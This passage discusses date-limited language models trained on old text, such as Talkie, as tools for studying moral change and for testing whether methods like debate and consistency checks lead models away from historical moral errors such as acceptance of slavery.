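The moral views of such models can differ sharply from modern ones. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.5 with Talkie, a model with 13 billion weights trained on English text from before 1930. Both models were given the same 12 unfinished sentences about subjects such as contraception and married women's paid work, and they took opposite sides on 10. Talkie called interracial marriage unsuccessful, "because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

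The team chose contested subjects, so this doesn't measure how much morality has changed in general. Talkie also doesn't show what people in 1930 believed. The researchers compared its verdicts with the oldest polls available, which date from after 1930, and the majority view matched Talkie's verdict on five of eight questions. Göttlich and colleagues caution that a model of this kind learns from the texts that happened to survive and were digitised.

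Yakura and colleagues then asked 240 people to predict the verdicts of either Talkie or GPT-5.5. Beforehand, participants on average thought that people a hundred years ago had valued kindness and honesty more than people do today. Those who worked with Talkie lowered their rating of the past from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale, while those who worked with GPT-5.5 hardly changed theirs. Presumably the Talkie group thought worse of the past because they disagreed with Talkie's verdicts, which would mean they judged the past by present standards, as PG-Predict does.

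### A model from before abolition

The earliest cut-off among the date-limited models in Luo and colleagues' survey is 1875, after the United States abolished slavery. Suppose somebody trained a model on English text up to 1780, and 80 per cent of the passages that take a side on slavery accept it while 20 per cent condemn it. The model will condemn slavery 20 per cent of the time if it samples its answers, and never if it always gives its most likely answer, because most of the passages share the same mistake.

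Checking facts and consistency might do better. English writers of the time condemned the enslavement of European sailors in North Africa, so a consistency check that swapped the sailors for Africans in Jamaica would expose a conflict. The model could resolve it by condemning both, or by claiming that the two groups differ in some important way. Defenders of slavery did claim this, and many of their claims were about matters of fact, for instance that Africans were less intelligent. Those claims were false, and a careful investigator could have found evidence against them even in 1780. So facts and consistency together could take the model a long way towards abolition. Some people already opposed slavery by then, including the Quakers in Philadelphia, who barred their members from owning slaves in 1776.

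Suppose the model does conclude that slavery is wrong. In 1780, most of its readers would have called this an error, and they would have had no equivalent of a 400-game match to correct them. People today would correctly say that the model was right, but the reason they are correct can't be that they live later.

Later opinion is not a reliable answer key for moral questions, as the history of forced sterilisation shows. In 1927, the US Supreme Court upheld a state law that allowed doctors to sterilise people whom officials considered unfit, and many educated people supported such laws. A model trained on text up to 1880 and graded against the opinion of 1927 would have lost marks for opposing forced sterilisation. Most people now think that answer key was wrong. They have to use their own moral judgement to decide which changes of opinion were improvements, and some of today's opinions may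 look as bad in a hundred years as that ruling does now.

A change in moral view is more likely to be an improvement if it followed from better information and survives criticism than if it followed from a conquest or a fashion. These are better reasons to trust the change than the fact that it came later. People who gave up slavery could usually say what they had overlooked, such as the testimony of enslaved people, and very few who have heard both sides want to go back. But reflection and debate are useful for the same reasons, so this test has the same limits as they do.

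Later opinion could still help researchers choose between training methods. They could train several models on text up to 1780, try to improve each with a different method, such as debate or consistency checks, and see which models come to reject slavery. This would test the methods on questions about which hardly anyone now disagrees. A method that repeatedly led models away from the moral mistakes common in their training text would deserve more trust.

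If the researchers tried 20 methods that each had a 10 per cent chance of passing by luck, the probability that at least one passed would be 88 per cent. They would also stop adjusting a method when its verdicts matched their own, so it might end up reproducing present opinion from old text. To guard against both problems, they could fix the method in advance and test it on other periods and other moral questions.

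Luo and colleagues mention a similar proposal for physics, the Einstein test, which asks whether a model trained only on science from before relativity could discover it. If the model produced a different theory, physicists could compare its predictions with observations, as astronomers did for Einstein's theory during the solar eclipse of 1919. If the model from 1780 condemned slavery and also condemned something that nearly everybody accepts today, the researchers would have to decide for themselves whether the second judgement was a discovery or a mistake.
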